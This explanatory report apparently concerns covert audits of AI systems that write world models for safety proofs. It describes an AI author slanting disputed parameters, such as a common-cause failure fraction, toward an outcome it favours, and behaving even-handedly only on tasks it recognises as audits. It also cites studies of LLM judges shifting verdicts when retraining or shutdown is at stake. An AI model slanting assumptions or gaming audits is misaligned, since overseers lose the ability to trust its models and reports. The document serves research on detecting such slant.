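# Disguised audit tasks for AI systems that write world models

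## What is an AI world-model author, and why audit it covertly?

In AI safety research, a world model is an explicit mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, used to predict what an action would cause. Epidemiologists write world models of outbreaks, and control engineers write them of aircraft. Some proposals for safe AI require a proof, before an AI system's plan takes effect, that the plan is acceptable according to a world model. Writing these models by hand is slow, and may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so the proposals often have an AI system write them. This system, the world-model author, chooses the variables, equations and numbers, including some numbers that the evidence doesn't settle.

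An AI author with a stake in the result could choose values for uncertain numbers that favour the outcome it prefers, while keeping each choice defensible. The system need not have an inner life to "prefer" an outcome in this sense; it is enough that training has left it with a tendency to write models under which certain plans pass. A disguised audit is one way to catch this. The auditor mixes modelling tasks whose results nobody will use into the author's ordinary work, and checks whether the author's choices follow the evidence or favour a particular outcome.

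### A proof about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and defined its three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows.

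One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could be used to make a pathogen. Nothing in a sequence's string of letters marks it as harmful, so the verifier needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. A verifier needs a world model whenever the specification concerns consequences in the world and not just the system's outputs.

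So the guarantee holds inside the model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and the plan has 100 steps, the bound is about 90%. A better proof can't raise this bound, because ε measures the model's error.

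Their answer to the worry is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them where people can inspect them. How much comfort this gives depends on how the model came about, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None. Assumptions stay implicit in the training data and in the system's design |
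| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models of what influences what, and how strongly), which people can test against models that humans have made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human domain experts audit in full |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
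| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

A large language model (LLM) that writes probabilistic programs could reach Level 2, Level 3 or possibly Level 4 on this scale, depending on how thoroughly people audit its programs. The paper names predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties with this route. Slant is a different difficulty, and the full expert audit at Level 3 does not obviously remove it. The experts audit the world model, which can pass even if the LLM would have made different choices if it had had a reason to favor the other outcome.

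### AI-written world models in 2026

AI systems already write world models, mostly small ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, calls the usual arrangement "code as world model". It is attractive because the LLM only writes the program, which then runs the same way every time and can be formally checked. Much of the work concerns games, but *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes an engineering system closer to the kind this report is about. One LLM agent turns a plain-language description into random variables, their probability distributions and the correlations between them. Ordinary code then computes the probability that the structure fails, so no LLM produces that number directly. This protects the arithmetic but not the inputs, because later agents leave the earlier agent's output unchanged, and a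 mistaken correlation would carry through to the result.

The automatic checks that researchers put on such models have a similar limit. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, accept an LLM-written model if the code parses, runs without breaking the rules it must always obey and, optionally, passes a second LLM's critique. They say this shows that the code is well behaved, not that its rules are correct. When a weak LLM wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, though none was right in every branch. (Most of the researchers work for Quome, whose software they tested, which makes the admission more telling.) *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a related failure in games, where a model can predict random play accurately but still be inadequate for choosing good moves. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering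 with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, counts seven articles on generating formal models for automatic checking, and describes work in which researchers still corrected the models by hand first.

Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds with £59m, is probably the largest public programme that builds on the guaranteed-safe idea. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the agency had dropped a plan to fund its own machine-learning team because commercial AI was improving so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

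World models remain part of the programme's plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects AI agents and human experts to develop them together, possibly for subjects such as epidemiology, climate and energy grids. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann writes that how far people can rely on AI for this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are, and she lists this among the programme's open questions.

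### Two sensors and one open number

A very small model shows what an expert review of assumptions can miss. A machine has two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown. Each has a probability p = 0.001 of failing when it should respond. The machine is in danger only if both fail together.

If the failures were independent, the chance of that would be p², one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning to illustrate how redundancy strengthens a safety bound, on the condition that the failures really are independent. Usually they are not quite. Two sensors from one factory share defects, and two sensors in one cabinet share heat and damp. So let a fraction c of each sensor's failures come from causes that strike both at once. These contribute cp. The remaining failures coincide only by chance, which contributes (1 − c)²p². Together:

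P(both fail) ≈ cp + (1 − c)²p²

This gives about 0.000011 with c = 1% and about 0.0001, roughly nine times as much, with c = 10%. If the safety specification allows 0.00005, the system passes at 1% but fails once c exceeds about 4.9%. The rest of the model has little effect on the result, because shared causes account for about nine tenths of the total even at c = 1%.

Engineers call this number the beta factor. The formula for two redundant channels in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a slide deck on the international standard for electronic safety systems, has the same structure, with a squared term for independent failures and a term proportional to beta for common-cause failures. Engineers have no way to read beta directly from the evidence. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat,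 describes the standard's method, in which an analyst answers 37 scored checklist questions. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers that method and others. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, the usual methods rest partly on expert opinion.

The trade site Instrumentation Tools reports that many plants use values of c from 1% to 5% where engineering practice is good, and that the figure can be substantially higher where it is not. This is a weak source, and the 10% in the example only illustrates "substantially higher". But the example doesn't depend on the 10%, because at c = 5% the joint failure probability is 0.000051, already just over the limit. The verdict therefore depends on c even within the range for well-run plants.

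An author that wanted this system to pass could write c = 2%, cite the checklist, and give sound reasons about separate wiring and different suppliers. A reviewer might have chosen 5% and could argue for it, but she could not call 2% a mistake.

The author can also adjust more than one number. Techniques de l'Ingénieur also notes that failure rates can differ by more than a factor of ten between databases, so p is open to dispute as well. With c = 3% and p = 0.002, the result is 0.000064 and the system fails. Lowering c to 2% and p to 0.0015 gives 0.000032, and the system passes comfortably. Each change would look small on its own, and a realistic world model may contain dozens of such choices.

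Dalrymple and colleagues allow for models that leave a quantity open within a set, with the verifier checking every case, so the author doesn't have to pick a single value. This is good practice and leaves less room for slant, but the limits of the set are still open to dispute. If a system passes at every value from 1% to 4% but not at every value from 1% to 10%, the range the author proposes can decide whether it passes. The reviewer could insist on the widest range anyone has defended, but if she does that for every open number at once, hardly any useful system will pass.

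### Why one model cannot show a slant

An error is a choice that the evidence or the mathematics rules out. If the author had multiplied c by p² where the formula has p, it would have reported a joint failure probability of about one in a million, and anyone redoing the algebra would have found the mistake. A slant is a systematic lean in disputed assumptions towards the outcome the author prefers. Each of the choices behind it can be one that an honest author might also make. For example, an honest author who has read the same evidence may also write c = 2%, in which case the two models are identical line for line. The authors differ in what they would have written if a low value of c had led to the unwelcome verdict, which nobody can tell from reading the model.

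A slant also differs from a fixed habit. Some authors, human or AI, are optimistic about shared failures and will estimate 2% regardless of the stakes. That habit may be dangerous, but a reviewer who knows about it can correct for it by raising every estimate. The same correction doesn't work for a slanted author, because its estimates move down in one task and up in the next, depending on what it stands to gain.

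Running the same task many times shows how much an AI author's choices vary by chance, but not whether they share a bias. If every run is biased the same way, the results will agree, and that agreement may even look like confirmation.

The disguised audit therefore compares the author's choices across tasks. The auditor writes modelling tasks whose results no one will use and presents them as ordinary assignments. Each task goes to several copies of the author, which cannot see each other's work, so that the auditor does not mistake one copy's chance choice for a tendency. The tasks come in reversed pairs, which give the same evidence on the disputed assumption but reverse the outcome it favours. Suppose the auditor suspects that the author favours a new AI-run safety controller. In one task the new controller depends on the two sensors, so a low c helps it to win approval. In the partner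 task the sensors belong to the old controller, which the plant will keep if it meets the limit, so a low c helps to block the new one. An author that follows the evidence will choose about the same c in both tasks. An author that favours the new controller will tend to choose a low c in the first and a high c in the second, and over enough pairs the auditor can distinguish this difference from chance.

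Real work alone cannot supply such pairs. When a model will inform an actual decision, that decision determines which value of c helps whom, and the auditor cannot reverse this. She has to invent at least one task in each pair, and usually both.

The audit has to be covert because an author that knows a result will go unused has no reason to slant it. If the author also expects to lose work or freedom after a bad showing, it has a reason to be scrupulous. It could then choose c even-handedly in every task it recognises as an audit and still slant the consequential ones, so the auditor would measure only its conduct under observation. Dalrymple and colleagues raise much the same objection to empirical testing in general, that a system may subvert a test by detecting features that occur only in the test environment. Guaranteed safe AI is meant to avoid relying on tests alone, but if an AI system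 writes the world model, part of the case for trusting the model rests on a test of its author, which has the same weakness.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gives an AI author disguised world-modelling tasks, repeats them across copies and reverses the favoured outcome. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, though some may exist, especially inside AI companies, which do not publish everything they test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) is the closest paper, and it deals with companies that serve AI models to the public and may deceive outside auditors. It describes a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm under study changed without notice, and cites earlier work on how a provider could bias its data sampling to fake fairness. Those companies have products to defend, and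 so far there is only indirect evidence about whether an AI system that writes world models would behave in a comparable way.

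## How does reversing the favoured outcome expose a slanted assumption?

Both tasks in a reversed pair give the same evidence, so the auditor can measure a slant by comparing the author's two values. She doesn't need the right value, which nobody knows for a number like c, the share of sensor failures that affect both sensors at once.

### Building a pair

Suppose the two sensors come as a sealed unit with a wiring diagram, a list of suppliers and a failure log from a test bench. The author gets the same documents in both tasks and has to choose a value for c. The documents would support any value from 1% to 10%. As before, the unit passes if c is below about 4.9%.

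In the approval task, the unit is part of the proposed AI controller, so a low c favours approving that controller. In the retention task, the unit is part of the conventional controller that the AI controller would replace, so a low c favours rejecting the AI controller. The auditor also writes a neutral task, in which the author models the unit for an equipment catalogue and no decision depends on the result.

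The table shows what five kinds of author might write if the evidence, read fairly, pointed to 3%. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Author | Approval task | Retention task | Neutral task | Retention ÷ approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the evidence | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Cautious about everything | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Favours the AI controller | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Cautious, and favours the AI controller | 4.1% | 6.1% | 5% | 1.5 |
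| Cautious only when a decision depends on the result | 5% | 5% | 3% | 1 |

A cautious author picks a high c in both tasks, so its caution cancels out when the auditor compares them. If it also favours the AI controller, its two values of c still differ, and here the difference decides the outcome. The AI controller's sensors pass at 4.1%, while the conventional controller's fail at 6.1%. The auditor should compare the values of c as well as the verdicts, because an author that favours the AI controller without being cautious would pass the unit both times, at 2.5% and 3.7%, and its verdicts would look even-handed.

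The neutral task detects an author that changes its behaviour whenever something is at stake, whichever side benefits. It also helps to locate a slant. If an author lowers c for the AI controller but treats the conventional one fairly, its neutral value will match its retention value.

The closest experiment to this three-way comparison concerns LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judges the same 1,520 answers and varied one sentence in the instructions. The neutral version mentioned no consequences. In the other versions, the judges were told that low scores would lead to the graded model being retrained, that low scores would lead to it being permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to it being deployed to millions of users. With the neutral version, the judges marked 33% to 39%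 of the subtly harmful answers to one safety benchmark's prompts as unsafe. That share fell by 6.0 to 7.1 percentage points when retraining was at stake, and by 4.0 to 9.8 points when deployment was. An auditor who compared only retraining with deployment would have found gaps of 1.3 to 2.7 points, not all in the same direction, and would have missed most of the shift.

Gupta and colleagues had expected strictness when deployment was at stake, and they suggest that training has given the judges a habit of avoiding conflict. But a lenient verdict helps the graded model in every one of their versions, because it either spares the model a penalty or gets it deployed. A judge that simply favoured the graded model would produce the same results. To separate these explanations they would have needed a version in which leniency hurts the graded model, i.e. a reversal. (Their overall significance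 test is also weaker than it looks. It counts 58 of 72 results as lenient, including some with no change at all, and it treats the results as independent although many share the same answers and the same neutral baseline.)

The experiment shows why an auditor can't rely on an author's stated reasons. One of the judges writes out its reasoning before answering, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences.

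### Tests that need no answer key

Software testers have long had to check outputs without knowing the right answer. A way to tell right outputs from wrong ones is called a test oracle, and many programs have none. Metamorphic testing instead runs a program on related inputs and checks how the outputs relate. For example, nobody may know the shortest walking route across a large city, but it should be equally long in both directions. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) says such relations are usually easier to predict than the outputs themselves. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reposting of the original proposal, notes that finding them generally takes knowledge of the subject. The method has a good record on ordinary software. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) credits it with finding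 147 confirmed bugs in two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI models whose answers people can't easily grade. Each check tests whether a model's answers to related inputs are related in the way correct answers must be. For example, rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling doesn't change its value, yet for some positions it changed a superhuman chess engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the experimenters made the suspect's record worse. These models are old, but the same logic applies to newer ones. When a model fails such a check, at least one of its answers must be wrong, even though nobody can say which.

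A reversed pair is a check of this kind, where P is "the evidence about c is the same" and Q is "c is the same", but here Q holds only on average. Two honest engineers with the same documents could write 2% and 4%, and so could two copies of an honest author, so one unequal pair proves nothing. Fluri and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in their forecasting tests. They asked exactly the same question four times to see how much of the inconsistency was random, and concluded that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations. It would probably explain much more in an audit of c, because the evidence supports such a wide range of values.

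AI companies already use reversed requests to look for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair asking for help from opposing political positions. A grader then checks whether the two responses show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Scores for even-handedness ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's two models scored 94% and 95%. An Anthropic model did the grading, although Anthropic reports that GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the even-handedness ratings in a subsample. An audit of c avoids this problem because the auditor compares two numbers and needs no grader. However, the political prompts openly ask for one-sided essays and are not disguised as real work, so a good score is weak evidence about the assumptions a model chooses on its own.

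In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. One example looks very much like a slanted assumption. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version of a loan application and rejected the other, although they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, but in the approval it argued that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would have found little to object to. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

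Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on known biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes and to hide this in its reasoning. The method found 85% of these biases and got the direction right for every one it found. An auditor of world models could run a similar test by secretly telling some copies to favour the AI controller. If the reversed pairs don't reveal this planted slant, finding no slant in the ordinary copies is only weak evidence that they have none.

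The same comparison works on people, and researchers have made it by assigning experts at random to opposing sides.

### How many pairs the auditor needs

Because honest copies vary, the auditor needs enough pairs to distinguish a slant from chance. A simple model gives the number. It uses the natural logarithm of c, so that a slant multiplies c by the same factor whether c is large or small:

- approval task: log c = log (evidence-based value) − b + noise
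- retention task: log c = log (evidence-based value) + b + noise

Here b is the size of the slant. When the auditor subtracts the approval line from the retention line, the evidence-based value cancels, leaving 2b on average. General caution would add the same amount to both lines, so it cancels too.

The noise has two parts. Copies that receive the same task will choose somewhat different values, with variance s², and averaging over k copies reduces this part to s²/k. The other part, t², is variance that copies share. If the description of one plant happens to mention an old accident, every copy that reads it may choose a higher c, and adding copies does not average this out. The mean of k copies on one task therefore has variance t² + s²/k, and the difference between two such means has twice that variance.

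Suppose the auditor raises an alarm only if the average difference over all n pairs is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. An honest author will then set off a false alarm 5% of the time. To catch a slanted author 90% of the time, 2b must be 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.93 standard errors, and the square of that is 8.56. Solving for n gives

n = 8.56 × 2(t² + s²/k) / (2b)²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives essentially the same formula for comparing two AI models on the same set of questions. The audit compares the two tasks in a pair instead of two models.

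Suppose b = 0.2 and t² = s² = 0.32. These values are guesses, because nobody has published measurements of them for an AI author of world models. A real auditor would estimate them from a pilot with many copies. With b = 0.2, an author that thinks the evidence supports 3% will typically write about 2.5% in the approval task and 3.7% in the retention task, as in the table above. The noise is much larger than this difference, so a single run will often land anywhere between 1.3% and 6.7%. In more than a third of pairs, this slanted author will write the higher figure in the approval task, which is the opposite of what its slant predicts.

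| Copies per task | Pairs needed | Runs in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69 | 138 |
| 2 | 52 | 208 |
| 4 | 43 | 344 |
| 10 | 38 | 760 |

With four copies of each task, the auditor has to invent 43 pairs instead of 69, but she has to run the author 344 times instead of 138. This is worthwhile if a convincing scenario takes an engineer several days and a run costs a few dollars. Adding more copies soon stops helping much, because even an unlimited number would leave her needing 35 pairs. Miller's general rule is that repeating a question stops helping once s²/k is small compared with the variation between questions.

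The number of pairs the auditor needs depends most on the size of the slant, b. Halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 quadruples that number, to 274 with one copy per task. A small slant can still be worth finding. A slant of 0.2 on c alone changes the verdict on the AI controller only if the evidence-based value lies between about 4.9% and 6.0%. But if the estimated danger is proportional to the product of ten disputed numbers, and the author slants each by 0.2, the final estimate is too low by a factor of more than seven.

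The neutral task needs more data than the reversed pair. Suppose the author multiplies c by e^0.2, an increase of about 22%, whenever a decision is at stake, whichever side benefits. To detect this, the auditor compares the average of the approval and retention values with the neutral value. The signal is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and with one copy per task she needs 206 sets of three tasks. An auditor with 69 sets could easily miss the increase.

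All these figures apply only if the auditor already knows the direction of the slant. Miller's version of the formula tests for a difference in either direction, which would raise the number of pairs from 69 to 85. The extra pairs are probably worthwhile, because asking an author what it prefers is a poor way to learn the direction. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight LLMs from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms across 27 tasks. All eight gave the humans higher ratings on average. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each source, with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet on one source. In this test the models tended to choose the algorithm, often even when its record was clearly worse. An auditor who had relied on the ratings would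 have tested for a slant in the wrong direction.

An auditor can easily overstate the strength of an audit by counting copies as separate pairs. With four copies per task, 43 pairs can look like 172, but copies of a task share a scenario, which can push them all the same way. Under the illustrative numbers, an auditor who made this mistake would falsely accuse an honest author about 15% of the time, not 5%. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, also warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error.

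Another mistake is to forget that both tasks in a pair are noisy. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a common shortcut, which several widely used formulas and tools make easy to take, gives half the number of pairs a paired comparison needs. In the formula above, the shortcut amounts to leaving out the factor of 2. The auditor would then stop at 35 pairs with one copy per task, and her chance of catching the slanted author would fall from 90% to about two in three.

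Miller advises against removing the variation between copies by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly an LLM picks its words. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeating the runs won't average out. It also doesn't make copies identical. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice as a judge on the same 500 prompts, at temperature zero and with the same model version, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of them. The overall score moved by only about one point, so the average was far steadier than individual verdicts.

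### What makes a reversal invalid

A reversal is valid only if it changes the stakes and leaves the evidence alone. Psychologists who study politically motivated reasoning have found this hard to do. In one of their standard designs, they describe the same research method to everyone but tell some people that it led to a conclusion they like, and others that it led to one they dislike. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that such designs are often confounded, because the switch also changes things other than motives that affect people's reasoning. Prior belief is an obvious candidate, since someone who hears that a method produced a very surprising result has some reason to doubt the method, whatever she would like to be true.

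The sensor example would have the same flaw if the conventional controller in the retention task had run for ten years without trouble. Ten years without a joint failure is evidence for a low c, and an honest author should use it. A slanted author's retention value would then fall towards its approval value, and the auditor might miss the slant. If the AI controller in the approval task were a new installation with modern, well-separated wiring, an honest author would have a reason to lower c there and would look slanted. The sensors in the example therefore come as a sealed unit with a test-bench log, which has nothing to do with either controller.

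A label can be evidence about the thing it describes. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, matched 495 AI jobs with similar non-AI jobs and asked 11 LLMs to estimate the salaries. They paired both job titles with both sets of job details, so that any remaining differences between the jobs would balance out. Replacing a non-AI title with an AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.17%. But the AI jobs in these pairs did pay 2.66% more, so part of the increase was a reasonable inference from the title. Trabelsi and colleagues could allow for this because they had official salary records, and they still found an excess of 7.3%. An auditor has no such records for c, so she can only write the documents so that the words "AI controller" give no technical reason to expect more or fewer shared failures, and she may not fully succeed.

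The disputed quantity must also not depend on the decision, just as the shared failures of a sealed unit don't depend on which controller the plant chooses. The repair time for a faulty sensor might depend on that choice, for instance if the AI controller comes with its own maintenance contract, and an honest author could then write different repair times in the two tasks. Fluri and colleagues note a related limit of their own checks, which as they stand are not suited to predictions that can influence the predicted outcome.

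A valid reversal shows that the choice of controller affects c, but the reason may not be a preference for AI. In the example, the AI controller is also the newer system. *BiasScope* (2026), a paper on finding biases in LLM judges, lists a "novelty bias", a tendency to favour new ideas over established solutions that may work better. An author with this bias would produce the same gap as one that favours AI. The auditor can separate the two biases by making the AI controller the established system and a conventional controller the newer one in half of her pairs. Novelty then favours the AI controller in only half the pairs, so its effect cancels in the average.

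The author's choice of c must also be able to change the outcome. If the documents supported only values from 1% to 3%, the unit would pass whichever value the author chose, and even an author with a strong preference would have no reason to slant c. The limit has to fall inside the disputed range, as 4.9% does, and be the same in both tasks.

Finally, no copy should see both tasks, or the results of either. A copy that remembered writing 2.5% in the approval task might write 2.5% again to be consistent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that prior scores left in an LLM judge's input compromise its independence, and that this can easily happen when one step of a workflow passes its output to the next. An author that keeps notes between assignments would need to keep separate notes for each task, or keep none for either.

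Before using a pair, the auditor can ask engineers with no stake in the result whether any difference between the two descriptions would justify a different c. She should expect to discard some pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues had an LLM check whether their paired applications differed only in the attribute under test, and the check removed 42% of the attributes they had planned to study. If an auditor lost pairs at the same rate, she would have to write about 119 to keep 69. Small flaws that vary from pair to pair do limited harm, since they add to t², which raises the number of pairs she needs. A flaw that all the pairs share is worse because it shifts the average, and collecting more pairs makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

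### Slants and errors that a reversal misses

Suppose a faulty software update could disable both sensors at once, and the author leaves this possibility out of both models. Both models then understate the danger by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the omission. Testers of ordinary software have a similar problem. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) proposes judging a metamorphic test by how much code runs for at least one of its inputs but not for all of them. A fault in code that runs for every input may distort all the outputs alike, so the relation the test checks still holds.

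An author could also leave out the faulty update only in the approval task, where this helps the AI controller. A reversed pair can reveal this slant, but an auditor who looks only at c will miss it. She will also miss a slant in the failure probability p if the author chooses c fairly. So she should compare the final probabilities as well as the assumption she first suspected.

Reversal also misses fixed habits that don't depend on the stakes. An author that has learned about shared failures mostly from manufacturers' brochures may write 2% in all three tasks even though the evidence supports 5%. This could do more damage than a slant, because it would let unsafe units pass for every controller. To find it, the auditor needs to compare the author's figure with outside evidence, such as field records or other people's models.

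The hardest case is a preference that the auditor has not thought of. The author may care little about AI controllers but favour one manufacturer, or whichever option will need more modelling later. If both controllers in the example come from the same manufacturer and need the same amount of modelling, an author with either preference will look even-handed. Arcuschin and colleagues reduced this problem by having an LLM read 30 sample inputs and suggest attributes that might affect decisions. This revealed some biases that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as one in favour of job applicants who speak Spanish. But they acknowledge that their method can find only biases that a person or model has proposed.

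Testing more suspected preferences takes more pairs for each one, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. *evalci* uses standard corrections for this, including Holm's method, which starts by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten suspected preferences, the strictest threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%, and under the illustrative numbers each preference needs about 120 pairs instead of 69. Testing all ten separately would take about 1,200 pairs. The auditor could use far fewer by varying several stakes independently within the same tasks, such as the manufacturer and the type of controller.

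## Have hidden and reversed tests worked on people and firms?

People and firms have faced every part of the disguised audit in some form, and an experiment on forensic experts combined nearly all the parts.

### Forensic experts on opposing sides

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to judge how dangerous an offender is. Both may use the same instrument, such as the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist scored from 0 to 40. Field studies have found that opposing experts tended to score the same offender in favour of whoever had hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini give two possible explanations in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014). Experts may slant their scores once a side has hired them, or lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way.

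Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, randomly assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to the prosecution or the defence and paid them to score case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the disguise. The researchers offered free training on two risk instruments to experts who would return a few weeks later to score files for an out-of-state "justice system" at $100 a file. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned. A retired lawyer met them in a borrowed university building, said he was working for their assigned side, and talked to them in that role for 15 minutes. The files came from old cases. Everyone received the same three, and some also received a fourth, about an offender with very low psychopathy. Only four of the 108 guessed that the job was fake.

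On all three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. This is a large difference, because two experts in a research setting score the same person within two points of each other 92% of the time. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Normal scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

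The same figures show that comparing a single pair of experts reveals little. If the gaps were spread evenly around three points, about as many fell below zero as rose above six, so the defence expert gave the higher score in roughly 29% of the pairings.

The bias was strong, though. The difference between the two sides reached 0.85 when divided by the spread of individual scores. On this scale, the slanted AI author that an auditor needed 69 pairs to catch had a slant of 0.5. By the same formula, she would need about 24 pairs to catch an author with a slant of 0.85.

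The bias was weaker on the second instrument, the Static-99, but did not disappear. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* describes the Static-99 as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. This suggests that making an author fill in a scored checklist for c, the share of sensor failures that affect both sensors at once, would reduce a slant but might not remove it.

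Asking the experts about their bias would have revealed very little. When the researchers later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to taking sides, public employees named private practitioners, and older and younger experts named each other. Murrie said that not every expert in the experiment showed bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But each expert worked for only one side, so the comparison cannot identify which ones did.

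The lawyer's talk is the weakest part of the reversal. The researchers wanted it to change only the experts' loyalty, but a prosecutor who talks for 15 minutes about a group of offenders may also make the offenders sound more dangerous, and an expert could reasonably treat that as evidence. An auditor of AI authors can avoid this problem more easily because she can write both tasks herself and keep almost every sentence the same.

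### Banks with something to gain from a low estimate

Banks write models whose results affect their own profits. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear the first losses. Under Basel II, an international standard that German banks adopted in 2007, a large bank may use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs. Supervisors have to approve the models first, but many banks have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

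Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower at the same time. They could do this because several banks often share one large loan, and American regulators collect each bank's estimate every quarter. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate was above or below the median.

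The banks with the least capital had the most to gain from low estimates of default probability, and they tended to report the lowest ones. Their estimates could be as much as one percentage point lower than those of banks with plenty of capital, which is a large gap given that the median estimate was 0.7% and the average 2.5%. A gap of that size could change the capital a bank needs for a typical loan by about a third.

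The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself as its capital rose and fell. This suggests a slant, and not just a fixed habit among bolder banks of holding little capital and making low estimates. The pattern was also stronger for large loans and for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less. And the estimates of low-capital banks explained the interest rates on their loans less well, as one would expect if the banks had left out some of what they knew. The published article, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reports the same pattern.

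This is still weaker evidence than an experiment. A bank's capital may fall for reasons that also change how it judges borrowers, and some of the 15 banks were in a trial period during which their estimates did not yet determine their capital. The comparison would also have missed the bias if all the banks on a loan had understated the risk by the same amount, because the median would have fallen with them. Similarly, an auditor who only checks whether copies of an AI author agree with one another would miss a bias that all the copies share.

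Behn and colleagues could check the estimates against what happened to the loans. They could also compare loans with different stakes, because German banks moved to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a firm could have loans from two banks that were estimating the same probability, when only one bank's capital depended on its estimate. The loans still under the old rules therefore worked like neutral tasks.

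For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. If a bank whose capital requirement did not depend on the estimate put a firm's risk of default at 0.40%, a bank whose requirement did depend on it would typically have reported about 0.28% to 0.31%. A supervisor who saw only the lower figure would have had little basis for calling it a mistake.

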